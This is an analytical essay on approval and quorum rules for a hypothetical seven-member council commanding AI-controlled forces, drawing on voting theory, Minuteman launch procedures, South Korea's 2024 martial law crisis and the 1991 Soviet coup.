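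In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) compared unanimity with majority rule in small and large groups. They used a Baron-Ferejohn game, in which one member proposes a division of a sum, the group votes, and a new round begins if the proposal fails. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule at both sizes, and proposals failed more often in larger groups. But the difference between the two rules was no greater in large groups, contrary to what the arithmetic suggests and what Miller and Vanberg had expected. The participants were dividing money, so the experiments are better evidence that unanimity changes how people bargain than of how long a council would take to respond to an attack.

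### When doubters approve

Members often won't know whether they want an order to pass, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. All seven may want to approve a good order and stop a harmful one, but each has only partial evidence about which it is. The chief engineer has seen test results, and the chief of the armed forces has read intelligence reports. Unanimity looks like the safest rule, since one member with bad news can stop the order.

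*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why a unanimity rule can fail. The paper studies juries, but its reasoning applies to any unanimous vote. A member's approval affects the outcome only if everyone else approves. If the others are voting on their own evidence, their approval means they have all seen good signs, so she may reasonably conclude that they are right and she is mistaken. As Feddersen explains in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, a juror who reasons this way leaves the decision to the group. If several jurors do so at once, they defer to evidence that nobody has.

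Suppose half of all proposed orders are harmful, and each member's evidence is right two times in three, independently of the others. Favorable evidence is then twice as likely for a good order as for a harmful one. If the other six members approve only on favorable evidence, their approvals together imply odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1, that the order is good. A seventh member with unfavorable evidence halves the odds to 32 to 1. If she considers blocking a good order as bad as approving a harmful one, she should still approve, so it isn't stable for every member to vote on her own evidence.

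In the stable pattern, members with good signs always approve and members with bad signs approve some of the time, just often enough that a doubter is indifferent between approving and refusing. Let p be the chance that a member's evidence is right, n the size of the council, and s the chance that a doubter approves anyway. A member approves a good order with probability p + (1 − p)s and a harmful one with probability (1 − p) + ps. The doubter is indifferent when

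[(p + (1 − p)s) ÷ ((1 − p) + ps)]ⁿ⁻¹ = p ÷ (1 − p).

The left side measures how strongly the other members' approvals suggest that the order is good, and the right side measures how strongly her own evidence suggests that it is harmful. With n = 7 and p = 2/3, s is about 0.70, so members who doubt the order approve it about 70% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Good orders that pass | Harmful orders that pass |
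|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each member votes on her own evidence | 5.9% | 0.05% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 48% | 22% |
| 4-of-7, each member votes on her own evidence | 83% | 17% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity approves more harmful orders and blocks more good ones than a simple majority does. Under unanimity, the share of harmful orders approved also rises with the size of the council, from 16% with three members to 22% with seven.

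Majority voting escapes the problem because a member's vote matters only when the other six are split three to three. Their evidence then cancels out, so she has reason to follow her own, but only if she considers approving a harmful order about as bad as blocking a good one. With the same evidence, following it makes sense under 5-of-7 if approving a harmful order is between 2 and 8 times as bad as blocking a good one, under 6-of-7 if it is between 8 and 32 times as bad, and under unanimity if it is between 32 and 128 times as bad. A council that chooses unanimity should therefore be sure that its members consider a wrongful approval that much worse, because otherwise some of them will approve orders they doubt.

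Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Each group voted on whether a jar was red or blue after each participant had seen one ball from it. Seventy percent of the balls matched the jar's colour, and one colour stood for guilt. Under unanimity without discussion, participants whose own ball suggested innocence still voted for guilt 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%.

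People voted against their own evidence, and more often in larger groups, but they adjusted less than the theory predicts. At the predicted rates, the chance of a wrongful conviction would rise from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six. At the observed rates, and if everyone whose ball suggested guilt voted for guilt, it would fall from 17% to about 7%. So the experiment supports the claim that unanimity makes doubters approve, but gives little support to the claim that larger groups under a unanimity rule wrongly approve more often.

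Members of a real council can also talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) added either communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model and found conditions under which jurors vote sincerely. Unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule. But talking works only if the members want very similar things. In later theoretical work, David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found that honest discussion is especially hard to sustain when members are unsure of each other's preferences and each has a veto. A council that includes both the head of government and the leader of the opposition is in that position.

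The order of voting may matter too. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that juries voting all at once behaved significantly differently from juries voting one after another, although theory predicts the same results for both. If a council's signing software displays "six of seven have approved", the last member sees a strong reason to stop worrying. It would be safer to make each member write down her doubts before she can see anyone else's answer.

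### A majority with a veto

Under unanimity, a member who doubts an order must either approve it, which hides her doubt, or refuse, which stops it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose letting each member consent, dissent or veto. An order passes if at least k members consent and nobody vetoes. Every member can still stop an order alone, but a dissent only counts against it.

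There are two types of member in their argument. Private-value members prefer the status quo whatever the evidence. They veto under the new rule and refuse under unanimity, so the order fails either way. The rules can therefore produce different results only when everyone is a common-value member, who wants to adopt a good proposal and reject a bad one. Under the new rule, these members can reveal bad evidence by dissenting, without deciding the matter alone. On a council of seven with the same two-thirds evidence as before and k = 4, they reach the right decision 83% of the time, compared with 63% under unanimity. No member of either type is worse off under the new rule, whatever evidence she has.

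A veto is still useful to common-value members whose evidence is strong enough. In the model, a bad sign justifies a veto by itself when it outweighs good signs from all the other members. With good signs as weak as those in the example, the bad sign would have to be at least 64 times as likely for a harmful order as for a good one. A chief engineer who finds that somebody has replaced the AI model might have evidence that strong. An uneasy feeling about the wording of an order would only be a reason to dissent.

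Bouton and colleagues assume that members have independent evidence, that they cannot share it fully and honestly before the vote, and that a clear status quo remains in place if the proposal fails. In their model, the advantage persists when common-value members differ in how cautious they are. But the rule also permits a second stable pattern in which nobody dissents and doubters either approve or veto, as they would under unanimity, so both rules produce the same results. They consider this pattern less likely, but a council that moves from unanimity to the new rule could easily keep its old voting habits. Bouton and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council to illustrate why such rules have replaced unanimity, and suggest that NATO consider one.

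The model includes members who always want to block but none who always want to approve, an assumption that is more troubling for a council that commands weapons. Suppose three members approve whatever their patron proposes, and he proposes a harmful order that each of the four honest members has a two-in-three chance of judging correctly. If the honest members who judge the order harmful vote against it but don't veto it, the patron needs only one of the four to misjudge it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%. The veto protects the council only if dissenters use it, so a member who suspects a bloc should veto at a much lower level of doubt than the model recommends. If everyone does so, the council is back to unanimity and its problem with holdouts.

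Majority rule with a veto is therefore better than unanimity for a council whose members are honest but only partly informed. When some members vote as a disciplined bloc, the veto rule is better only if members can recognise when to stop treating one another's approvals as evidence.

### Refusing to sign and objecting in time

Voting theory treats a veto as a choice on a ballot, but a gate that checks digital signatures receives only approvals. If six of seven members have signed, the gate's records don't show whether the seventh refused, was asleep or had her signing device stolen. A council can therefore build a veto in two different ways.

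One form of veto requires a particular member's signature on an order, and she vetoes the order by withholding it. Nobody can intercept this veto, because it involves no message. An attacker who wants the order to go through has to obtain her signature by force, theft or deceit. The disadvantage is that her absence also blocks orders, so the council needs a provision for a veto-holder who disappears.

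In the other design, once an order has enough approvals, the gate holds it for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and releases it unless a valid objection arrives. Like an approval, an objection needs a signature, or an outsider could freeze the system with forged objections. It should also cover one exact text with one serial number. Every member must receive the text at the start of the period, and the gate needs a clock that nobody can move forward.

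This second veto fails if the objection can't get through. A captor with four approvals could lock the judge in her house for twelve hours or cut her telephone line. The custodian could more quietly discard her message at the data centre. Under 4-of-7 with a right to object, one member can freeze the system if objections get through, and four can seize it if they don't. The two numbers add up to five instead of the usual eight.

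A gate could make silence safer by requiring a signed approval, abstention or objection from all seven members before an order proceeds. A captor would then gain nothing by cutting off the judge, but one missing member could again stop everything. If the gate required only five replies, orders could pass with two members absent, but a captor could suppress up to two objections. Every design faces this tradeoff because the gate receives no reply whether a member is absent or the line is jammed.

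The waiting period also delays every order that nobody opposes. Twelve hours may be tolerable for moving vehicles but would be too long for shooting down a missile. A court's veto over unlawful orders could work in either of the same two ways. The council could need the court's signature in advance, as with a search warrant, or the court could have a limited time to object.

He and Yu's system for checking AI agents combines approvals and objections in one rule. Each evaluator can approve, reject or abstain. Let A be the number of approvals, R the number of rejections, k the approvals required and r the number of rejections that stops an action. The decision is:

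- reject, if a veto-holder rejects or R ≥ r;
- approve, if no veto-holder rejects, R < r and A ≥ k;
- escalate, in every other case.

Applied to the council with k = 4, r = 3 and a veto for the judge, the rule gives these results:

| Approve | Reject | Abstain or don't answer | The judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | approves | approve |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | rejects | reject |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | approves | reject |
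| 3 | 2 | 2 | approves | escalate |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | doesn't answer | approve |

In the third row, four approvals are normally enough, but the rejection limit lets three active rejections override them. The rule therefore acts like 5-of-7 when everybody answers and like 4-of-7 when some members are silent. In the last row, an order passes because the judge is out of reach and cannot reject it, which is a weakness of any active veto. He and Yu deal with this outside the formula, with software that escalates if a required class of evaluators is missing. On the council, this would mean that the judge had to answer before any order could pass.

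Escalation is harder to transfer, because a cloud system can send a doubtful case to a human reviewer, but the council has no authority above it. If disputed orders go to the head of government, he has a reason to create disputes. He and his two appointees could provide three approvals, and he could keep two other members from answering, then approve the order himself when it is escalated to him. An escalated order could instead return to the full council after a day, or go to a larger body in which the same bloc is a smaller share. The treatment of emergencies in He and Yu is easier to copy. The approval requirements may change in an emergency, but the limits on the action, the record and the review afterwards remain compulsory.

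### How Minuteman crews vote

The American land-based nuclear force has used a system of votes for decades. Only the president can authorise a launch of its Minuteman III missiles, so the votes come after the decision and govern its execution. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese published by one of the Air Force wings that operate the missiles, describes the procedure.

Crews of two officers sit in underground launch control centers and need codes to enable a missile. To launch it, the two officers must simultaneously turn a key and three cooperative launch switches, which sends one "launch vote" to the missile. A launch takes one vote from each of two separate crews. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says the switches in the Delta One center were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both keys. The second vote had to come from another launch control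 center or an airborne command center.

The procedure requires unanimity within each center, so either officer can veto the crew's vote by leaving a switch alone. Votes from any two crews are enough to launch. Five centers normally share a squadron's missiles, so if all five received an order, four would have to withhold their votes to prevent a launch from the ground.

A crew can also object actively by trying to inhibit a launch, but according to Wiese, several other centers can override the attempt. The designers required two votes to prevent a launch without the president's order, which the Air Force calls nuclear surety, and included the override to ensure a launch when he gives one, which it calls positive control. Even if every crew were compromised, the missiles could be set to accept radio commands from an aircraft.

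The Air Force can override a lone objector because it doesn't ask crews whether a launch is wise. Someone else has already decided that, so inhibiting a valid order looks like a malfunction or sabotage. The Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people with access to the weapons, therefore tries to identify officers who might refuse to turn their keys as well as those who might turn them without an order. A council, however, exists to judge the order itself, and a lone objector may be the only member who has noticed something wrong.

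The Minuteman arrangement therefore suits the machinery below the council better than the council itself. A state with several gates could require two of them, in different places and under different custodians, to confirm the council's signatures before an order takes effect. One gate could block an order with invalid signatures, and several could override a gate that had broken down or been captured. The airborne backup is a more doubtful model, because anyone trying to seize the system would look for a route that bypasses every gate.

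The council could also allow objections that other members can override. Suppose an order needs four approvals, but a valid objection within twelve hours raises the requirement to six. One member could then delay an order but not stop it, which limits what a holdout can demand. For the patron who already has three members, one objection would cut the chance of capture from 34% to 0.37%, the same reduction as moving from a 4-of-7 rule to a 6-of-7 rule. This protection works only if the objection reaches the gate.

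Neither the Air Force's article nor the Park Service's explains what happens to a single launch vote if no second one follows. A council would have to settle the same question for its approvals. If approvals never expire, a bloc could collect them over several months from members who agreed in different circumstances and have since changed their minds. Each approval should therefore expire after a short time, and members should be able to withdraw theirs until the order takes effect.

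## Quorums when members are absent or under arrest

An approval is useful only if the member is free to give it, and people who seize power often start by arresting those who could stop them. The effect of an arrest on a council depends on whether an order needs a majority of all the seats, of the members who attend, or of the members still at liberty.

### A majority of whom?

Suppose the council of seven adopts a common committee rule. A vote counts only if at least four members take part (the quorum), and an order passes if more than half of those present approve it. When only four attend, three can command the system. If an order instead needs a majority of all seven members, it takes four approvals no matter how many attend.

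With a quorum of q and a majority of those present, the smallest group that can command has

⌊q ÷ 2⌋ + 1

members, where the brackets mean rounding down. Raising the quorum from four to five doesn't help, because three is also a majority of five. The quorum has to reach six before this rule demands as many approvals as a majority of all seven.

Abstentions can further lower the number of votes needed to pass an order, because some bodies count only votes for and against. In such a body, if four members attend and three abstain, the fourth can pass the order alone.

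| Rule for seven members | Fewest approvals that can pass an order | Fewest absences that stop every order |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast, quorum of four | 1 | 4 |
| Majority of members present, quorum of four | 3 | 4 |
| Majority of all seven members | 4 | 4 |
| Majority of members still at liberty, no quorum | 1, if the other six are gone | 7 |

A quorum rule can also cause opponents of an order to help pass it by attending. Suppose three members want an order and the other four don't. If all four opponents attend, they defeat it by four votes to three. If all four stay away, it fails for lack of a quorum. But if only one or two attend, they supply the quorum and lose the vote. An opponent who can't reach her colleagues therefore doesn't know whether she should attend.

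The rule can also produce contradictory orders, even if nobody signs twice. The head of government, the defence minister and the chief of the armed forces could meet with the judge and outvote her to pass one order. The opposition leader, the auditor and the engineer could later meet with her and outvote her to pass a conflicting one. Both meetings would have a quorum, and each order would have three approvals. If orders needed a majority of all members, neither would pass.

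### What an arrest achieves

Suppose again that a patron controls three members and the other four are independent. Under a fixed threshold of four, he can freeze the council by arresting one independent member, because each side then has only three approvals. Further arrests gain him nothing, because he still has only three approvals and can't issue an order.

Now suppose the threshold shrinks with the council, so that an order needs a majority of the members still at liberty. After one arrest six members remain, a majority is four, and the patron is still stuck. After a second arrest five remain, a majority is three, and he commands the system. If n is the size of the council and b the size of his bloc, the number of arrests he needs is

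n − 2b + 1.

A leader who has council members arrested could force them to approve his orders. Their approvals would count whether the threshold is fixed or falls when members are absent or under arrest.

| Members the patron already controls | Arrests he needs under a shrinking majority | Members he must compel to sign under a fixed threshold of four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
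| 0 | no number is enough | 4 |

Under a shrinking majority, an attacker needs to coerce only half as many members as he would need to remove, because a coerced member takes a vote from the other side and adds one to his, while a removed member only takes one away. But coercion requires the captives' cooperation, or at least their devices and codes, whereas removal only requires keeping members from voting. A fixed threshold therefore protects the council against arrests but not against coercion. Under either rule, an attacker who arrests k members and makes them all sign controls the system.

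As a compromise, a council could normally require five approvals and accept four, but never fewer, once it has confirmed that a member is missing. The patron would still have a reason to make arrests. If he arrests one independent member and the threshold drops to four, he needs only one of the three remaining independent members. With the same 10% odds as before, his chance of capturing the system rises from 5.2% to 27%.

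### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's constitution counts some majorities from the members present and others from the full membership. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), Article 49 requires a majority of all National Assembly members to attend for ordinary decisions and a majority of those present to agree. The Assembly has 300 seats, so 151 members must attend, and if only 151 do, 76 can pass a bill. Article 77 lets the president proclaim martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of all members, or 151, vote to ask him to.

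President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (2024), soldiers broke a second-floor window of the Assembly building and began entering at 00:34. The speaker took the chair a minute later and opened the session at 00:47. He put a motion to lift martial law to the vote at 01:00, and it passed at 01:02. Both the blog and the Library of Congress (2024) report that 190 of the 300 members were present and all of them voted in favour.

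The motion had 39 votes to spare. With 110 members already missing, the troops would have had to keep out 40 more to defeat it. The ordinary rule would have been no easier to satisfy that night, because it also requires 151 members to be present. It would have been easier only if some members had attended to vote against the motion.

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In its verdict, which the Korea Herald published in translation as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court found that Yoon had told the army's special warfare commander and others that the quorum seemed not to have been met, and that they should break down the doors and drag the people out. The police sealed off the National Assembly grounds, so some members climbed the wall and others never got in. The defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate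 14 people, including the speaker and the party leaders, in case they had to be arrested.

If the arrests had succeeded, they would have kept martial law in force. Yoon needed no vote in the Assembly to impose it, but ending it took 151 votes. Because that threshold was fixed regardless of how many members attended, every absence had the same effect as a vote to keep martial law. The court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. A council that commands 300 autonomous vehicles should not count on similar passivity in how the vehicles carry out orders.

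The Assembly amended the Martial Law Act in July 2025 to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the speaker's approval, as the BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025) reports. This protects the vote only if soldiers obey the law. A constitutional amendment drafted in 2026 would have protected the vote better. Martial law would have lapsed if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, so locking members out would have ended it. A council can likewise make every order expire unless the council renews it, although an enemy could then end a defensive order by keeping members apart.

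A declaration of martial law must go before a Cabinet meeting, which also requires a quorum. The Constitutional Court found that there was no deliberation because Yoon had only briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers, without inviting their views. Prosecutors argued that he first called six members without planning a formal meeting, then summoned more at Prime Minister Han Duck-soo's suggestion to reach the quorum, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). Yoon had testified that he planned a meeting all along. On 26 November 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal for perjury over that testimony, holding that suspicion alone couldn't establish guilt, so his reason for calling the extra ministers remains in dispute.

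Other judgments went against him. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld an eight-year sentence, partly for violating the rights of nine Cabinet members whom he had not invited or had notified too late, as KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports. The sentence also covered falsifying the official proclamation to hide the lapse and then destroying it. Whoever sends the invitations can pick a quorum that suits them. On the council of seven, the patron could call only his three members and the most pliable of the other four. A gate that accepts majorities of those present should therefore check that all seven members received notice, and reject any approval signed after the order has taken effect.

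The insurrection case is still open. The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the judges did not consider an unlawful declaration of martial law to be insurrection in itself, and treated sending the army to stop the Assembly from functioning as the decisive act. They also found that the army and police had orders to seal the premises and arrest important opposition figures. Yoon appealed, and Qazinform's *S. Korea Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) gives 26 January as the date for the appeal court's verdict.

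### A court without enough judges

The Constitutional Court had nearly lost its own quorum two months before martial law. CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment* explains that the law requires at least seven of the court's nine judges to hear a case and six votes to uphold an impeachment. In October 2024 three judges were about to retire and nobody had appointed successors, which would have left six judges, too few to hear any case.

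This would have harmed officials who were waiting for a ruling. Under Article 65 of the constitution, an impeached official loses her powers until the court decides her case. The Assembly had impeached Lee Jin-sook, the chair of the Korea Communications Commission, in August, and without seven judges she might have stayed suspended indefinitely. She asked the court for relief, and on 14 October it suspended the seven-judge requirement.

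The court could relax the quorum because a statute sets it, but the six-vote requirement for removing an official is in Article 113 of the constitution and stayed in place. The change let six sitting judges decide cases without making removal easier, since all six would have had to vote for it. If the threshold had been two-thirds of the judges present, four of the six could have removed a president. New judges had joined by the time the court ruled on Yoon, and it removed him by eight votes to none, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

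A council could let its quorum fall in an emergency while still requiring the same number of approvals. It would also need a rule for who can declare the emergency. A court that suspends its own quorum is ruling on its own case, and a council that has lost its quorum can't validly vote to lower it. The founders would have to build the exception into the approval gate beforehand or give the decision to another body.

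### Staying away on purpose

Members can also use absence as a tactic. When the Assembly voted in May 2026 on the amendment about martial law, the 106 members of Yoon's former party refused to attend. The amendment needed two-thirds of all 286 members, or 191. Only 178 were present, so the vote was invalid (Son 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*). Because the threshold was based on the full membership, staying away had the same effect as voting no.

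A member can also lose the use of its veto by being absent, as the Soviet Union did in 1950. The United Nations Security Council then had eleven members, and under Article 27 of the UN Charter a decision on substance needed seven votes, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. From January the Soviet delegate boycotted the council because the Nationalist government on Taiwan held China's seat, rather than the new Communist government in Beijing. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. That day the council called for the fighting to stop and for the North to withdraw, by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining. Two days later it recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack, with exactly the seven votes it needed. Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not vote. On 7 July the council asked members to put their forces under American command.

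The Soviet Union called these resolutions illegal because a permanent member had not concurred. The Charter's literal wording supports that view, since an absent state has not voted for anything. But the council already let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, and the other members extended this practice to absence. They treated the veto as an objection that a member had to make, although the Charter's wording is closer to requiring each permanent member's approval. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, and the council could do little more about Korea over his opposition. That November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace procedure, which lets it recommend action when a veto blocks the council.

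The Soviet delegate had chosen to stay away, but the Security Council's practice of not counting an absence as a veto would have applied equally to a delegate who was locked in a room. Similarly, a judge loses her veto if her objection can't reach the gate.

### Gorbachev's briefcase

In August 1991 members of the Soviet government tried to depose President Mikhail Gorbachev and confined him to his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. Three officers on duty in a guesthouse about 100 metres away kept his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also had terminals.

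*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates evidence that the prosecutors Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov collected. At 16:32 on 18 August, all the equipment in the guesthouse went dead except a radio telephone to the local exchange, and after 17:00 the exchange stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that the cut would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The KGB, the security service, controlled the telephones and the gates, and its guards turned away the relief crew the next morning.

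In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's link to the nuclear forces, heard after 17:00 that the link was down for unknown reasons. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By then he had heard about the coup on the radio, and he drew his own conclusion about the cause. His superior ordered the crew back to Moscow. The crew erased the memory of the president's terminal, left the residence by 14:00 on 19 August and flew out with the terminal at 19:40.

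Several people have described who could have launched the missiles in those three days. Their accounts appear in Tsypkin, in the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), printed as the coup collapsed, and in The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, which draws on an article that Stepankov published later. The National Security Archive (2021) published the Soviet record of what Gorbachev told US Senator Sam Nunn that September.

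| Source of the claim | Who could have launched? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Boldyrev, in evidence | Nobody: disconnecting the president's terminal disables the whole command system | Tsypkin |
| Yuri Maslyukov, head of the commission that supervised the arms industry | The General Staff could retaliate without the president's authorisation | Tsypkin |
| Stepankov, the prosecutor | The top generals of the army and the KGB; the briefcase was not essential | The Moscow Times |
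| General Moiseyev, soon after the coup | Nobody with a briefcase: he had changed the codes and made all three useless | The Moscow Times |
| Roald Sagdeyev, former director of the Soviet space programme | The chief of staff, by merging codes that Gorbachev and Yazov held | Los Angeles Times |
| Gorbachev | The weapons never left central control | National Security Archive |

Of these witnesses, Boldyrev deserves the most weight on the president's link, because he ran the system and gave evidence to prosecutors. Moiseyev had reason to present himself as the man who kept the weapons safe, since early reports named him as a supporter of the coup. The Los Angeles Times later printed a correction saying that nobody had established this. Sagdeyev spoke by telephone from Washington and had run a space programme, not a nuclear command. Gorbachev had no communications at the time, and Nunn left unconvinced.

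A distinction in The Moscow Times may reconcile Boldyrev's account with Maslyukov's. Authorising codes, like those in the briefcase, show the military that a launch is permitted, while enabling codes, which the military held, make the missiles physically able to fire. Cutting off the president could therefore have disabled the normal way to authorise a launch while leaving the General Staff another way to retaliate. This fits most of the evidence, but nobody has published enough about the system to confirm it. Tsypkin cites sources who say that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases once Gorbachev's had vanished, and that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any commands from the plotters. He concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal, and that the weakness was political.

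The popular story that the plotters held the launch codes is less well supported. The evidence of the officers who looked after the terminal places it at Foros until 19 August. However, Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported that the plotters had the codes for 76 hours, and Russian Life (2016) says that Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, took the briefcase away on 18 August.

The cut looked like an accident, and Boldyrev did not realise there had been a coup until more than 15 hours after the link was lost. That delay is the more useful lesson for a council. Its gate could require each member to send a signed message at fixed times and alert all the others when a message is missing, without waiting for an explanation. Different services should run the lines that carry these messages. Tsypkin reports that Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's successor in the Kremlin, broke up the KGB, and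 that when Vladimir Putin later put parts of it back together, he kept leaders' bodyguards and communications outside the main security service.

### Deputies and remote approval

The simplest remedy for an absent member is a named deputy. Suppose each member and each deputy has a 10% chance of being unavailable, independently. A seat is then empty only when both are missing, which happens 1% of the time. The chance that a 4-of-7 council deadlocks for lack of a quorum falls from 0.27% to about one in three million. Someone trying to block the council by arresting members would have to detain eight people instead of four.

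But deputies make capture easier. If either the member or the deputy can sign for a seat and each has a 10% chance of capture, a seat is compromised 19% of the time, and the chance of capture under 4-of-7 rises from 0.27% to 2.8%. A patron who needs one more approval can try eight people instead of four, and his chance of success rises from 34% to 57%. The gate can reduce this risk by accepting a deputy's approval only after the member has been silent for a day, and by letting the member cancel it. But this rule gives a captor who knows that the deputy is friendly to him a reason to make the member disappear.

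How a deputy is appointed therefore matters more than how many deputies there are. Gorbachev's legal successor was his vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, the figurehead of the junta. Under the succession rules that Tsypkin describes, the military would have activated a backup briefcase for Yanaev if Gorbachev died or left office. There is no evidence that Yanaev received one, and Tsypkin suggests that the officers in charge were in no hurry to give it to him. In South Korea the prime minister acts for a president who can't serve. Han did so after the Assembly impeached Yoon, and he is now in prison. In November 2026 the Supreme Court sent part of his case back for retrial but upheld his conviction for his role after the declaration of martial law, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court orders retrial of ex-PM Han in martial law case*. Each council member should name her own deputy,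 subject to confirmation by a body that the head of government doesn't control. A member and her deputy should not live or travel together.

If the Korean members could have voted from home, they wouldn't have had to climb over the wall, and soldiers around one building would have achieved little. When a council approves orders remotely, its members don't have to gather where a single unit could arrest them all, and those who are travelling can still take part.

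Remote signing removes witnesses. In a meeting room, members can see that a colleague is frightened or that somebody else is using her device, but the gate that checks approvals receives only a signature. A captor can work through the members one at a time without the others noticing, and whoever runs the network can cut some of them off. A council could ask members to sign in pairs at several secure sites run by different services. A captor would then need to control more than one site, and each member would have a witness. Signing in pairs takes longer, though, and a missing partner could prevent an available member from signing.

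### Signing under duress

A duress signal lets a captive member pretend to cooperate. The member's signing device accepts two codes. The usual code produces an approval, while the other produces what looks to the captor like an approval but alerts the gate that the member is under threat.

The signal fails if the captor can tell which code she used. He will soon know if the vehicles don't move, so the gate must delay all orders by the same amount or hide its response some other way. He may also know that a second code exists and demand both, and she would then have to lie about which is which. The gate must be able to recognise the signal, so a custodian with access to its records could tell him which code it is. If he holds several captives, he can question them separately and compare their answers.

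The council also has to decide what the duress signal does. Suppose a captor holds all seven members and orders them to sign, and each has an independent 50% chance of sending the signal. If a signal cancels only that member's approval, the captor gets the four valid approvals he needs half the time. If a single signal stops the order, he succeeds only when all seven fail to send one, which happens 0.8% of the time. The stricter rule works far better against a captor, but it gives every member a secret veto. A member who wants to block an order could approve it in front of her colleagues, send the signal and later claim that somebody had threatened her.

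The council can limit false signals by giving each signal only a temporary effect and investigating it. The gate could hold the order for a day and alert a court, which would send someone to see the member in person. If the court found her safe and willing, it could let the order proceed. A member who repeatedly sent false signals would have to explain them. The court's officers must be able to reach the member, and the gate must not release the order merely because the day has passed.

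Some captives refuse to cooperate, as Gorbachev did when the plotters at Foros asked him to sign a declaration of emergency. But a quorum rule has to allow for members who lack the courage to refuse, or whose captors are also holding their children.

### Suspension and incapacity

If the council knows that somebody has kidnapped a member or stolen her device, it can tell the gate to ignore her approvals for a while. During the suspension, her captor gains nothing by forcing her to approve commands. The effect on the other members depends on whether the threshold is fixed. If it is, a suspended member counts as absent, and the other six still need four approvals. If the threshold shrinks as members are suspended, the remaining members need fewer approvals to command the system.

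The number of votes needed to suspend a member also matters. If three are enough, the patron's bloc can suspend one of the four independent members and freeze the council without arresting anyone. If it takes four, the power to suspend lets the bloc do nothing that four members couldn't already do with an ordinary order. Under a shrinking majority, however, the bloc and one independent member who sided with it for a single day could suspend the other three. The council would then have four active members and a majority of three, so the bloc could govern even if the fourth member changed her mind.

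South Korea's impeachment rules show the risk of making suspension easy. A majority of all Assembly members can impeach most officials, who then lose their powers until the Constitutional Court rules. The court counted 22 impeachment motions between President Yoon's inauguration and his declaration of martial law, and said they had raised concerns that the Assembly was using impeachment to put political pressure on the government. It noted that several senior officials had lost their powers while awaiting judgment, but held that none of this justified martial law. On a council, a suspension should expire after a few days unless a body outside the council renews it. Permanently replacing the member should be a separate decision that also requires new key shares.

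Members may be ill as well as captive, and somebody has to decide when they can't serve. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment to the United States Constitution provides a model:

- The vice-president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to do the job. Congress may name another body to replace the department heads.
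- The vice-president immediately becomes acting president.
- The president can reply in writing that no inability exists. He then resumes his powers unless the vice-president and the majority repeat their declaration within four days.
- If they do, Congress decides, normally within 21 days. The president stays out of power only if two-thirds of both houses vote that he is unable to serve. Otherwise he returns.

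The procedure lets insiders act quickly but requires outsiders to confirm their decision, and it favours the president if the outsiders are divided. A council could adopt the same sequence. Four of the other members could declare a colleague unable to serve, her deputy would take the seat, and the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to keep her out. Because the deputy fills the seat, the threshold and the denominator stay the same. Unlike the vice-president, the deputy should have no say in the declaration, because she gains from it.

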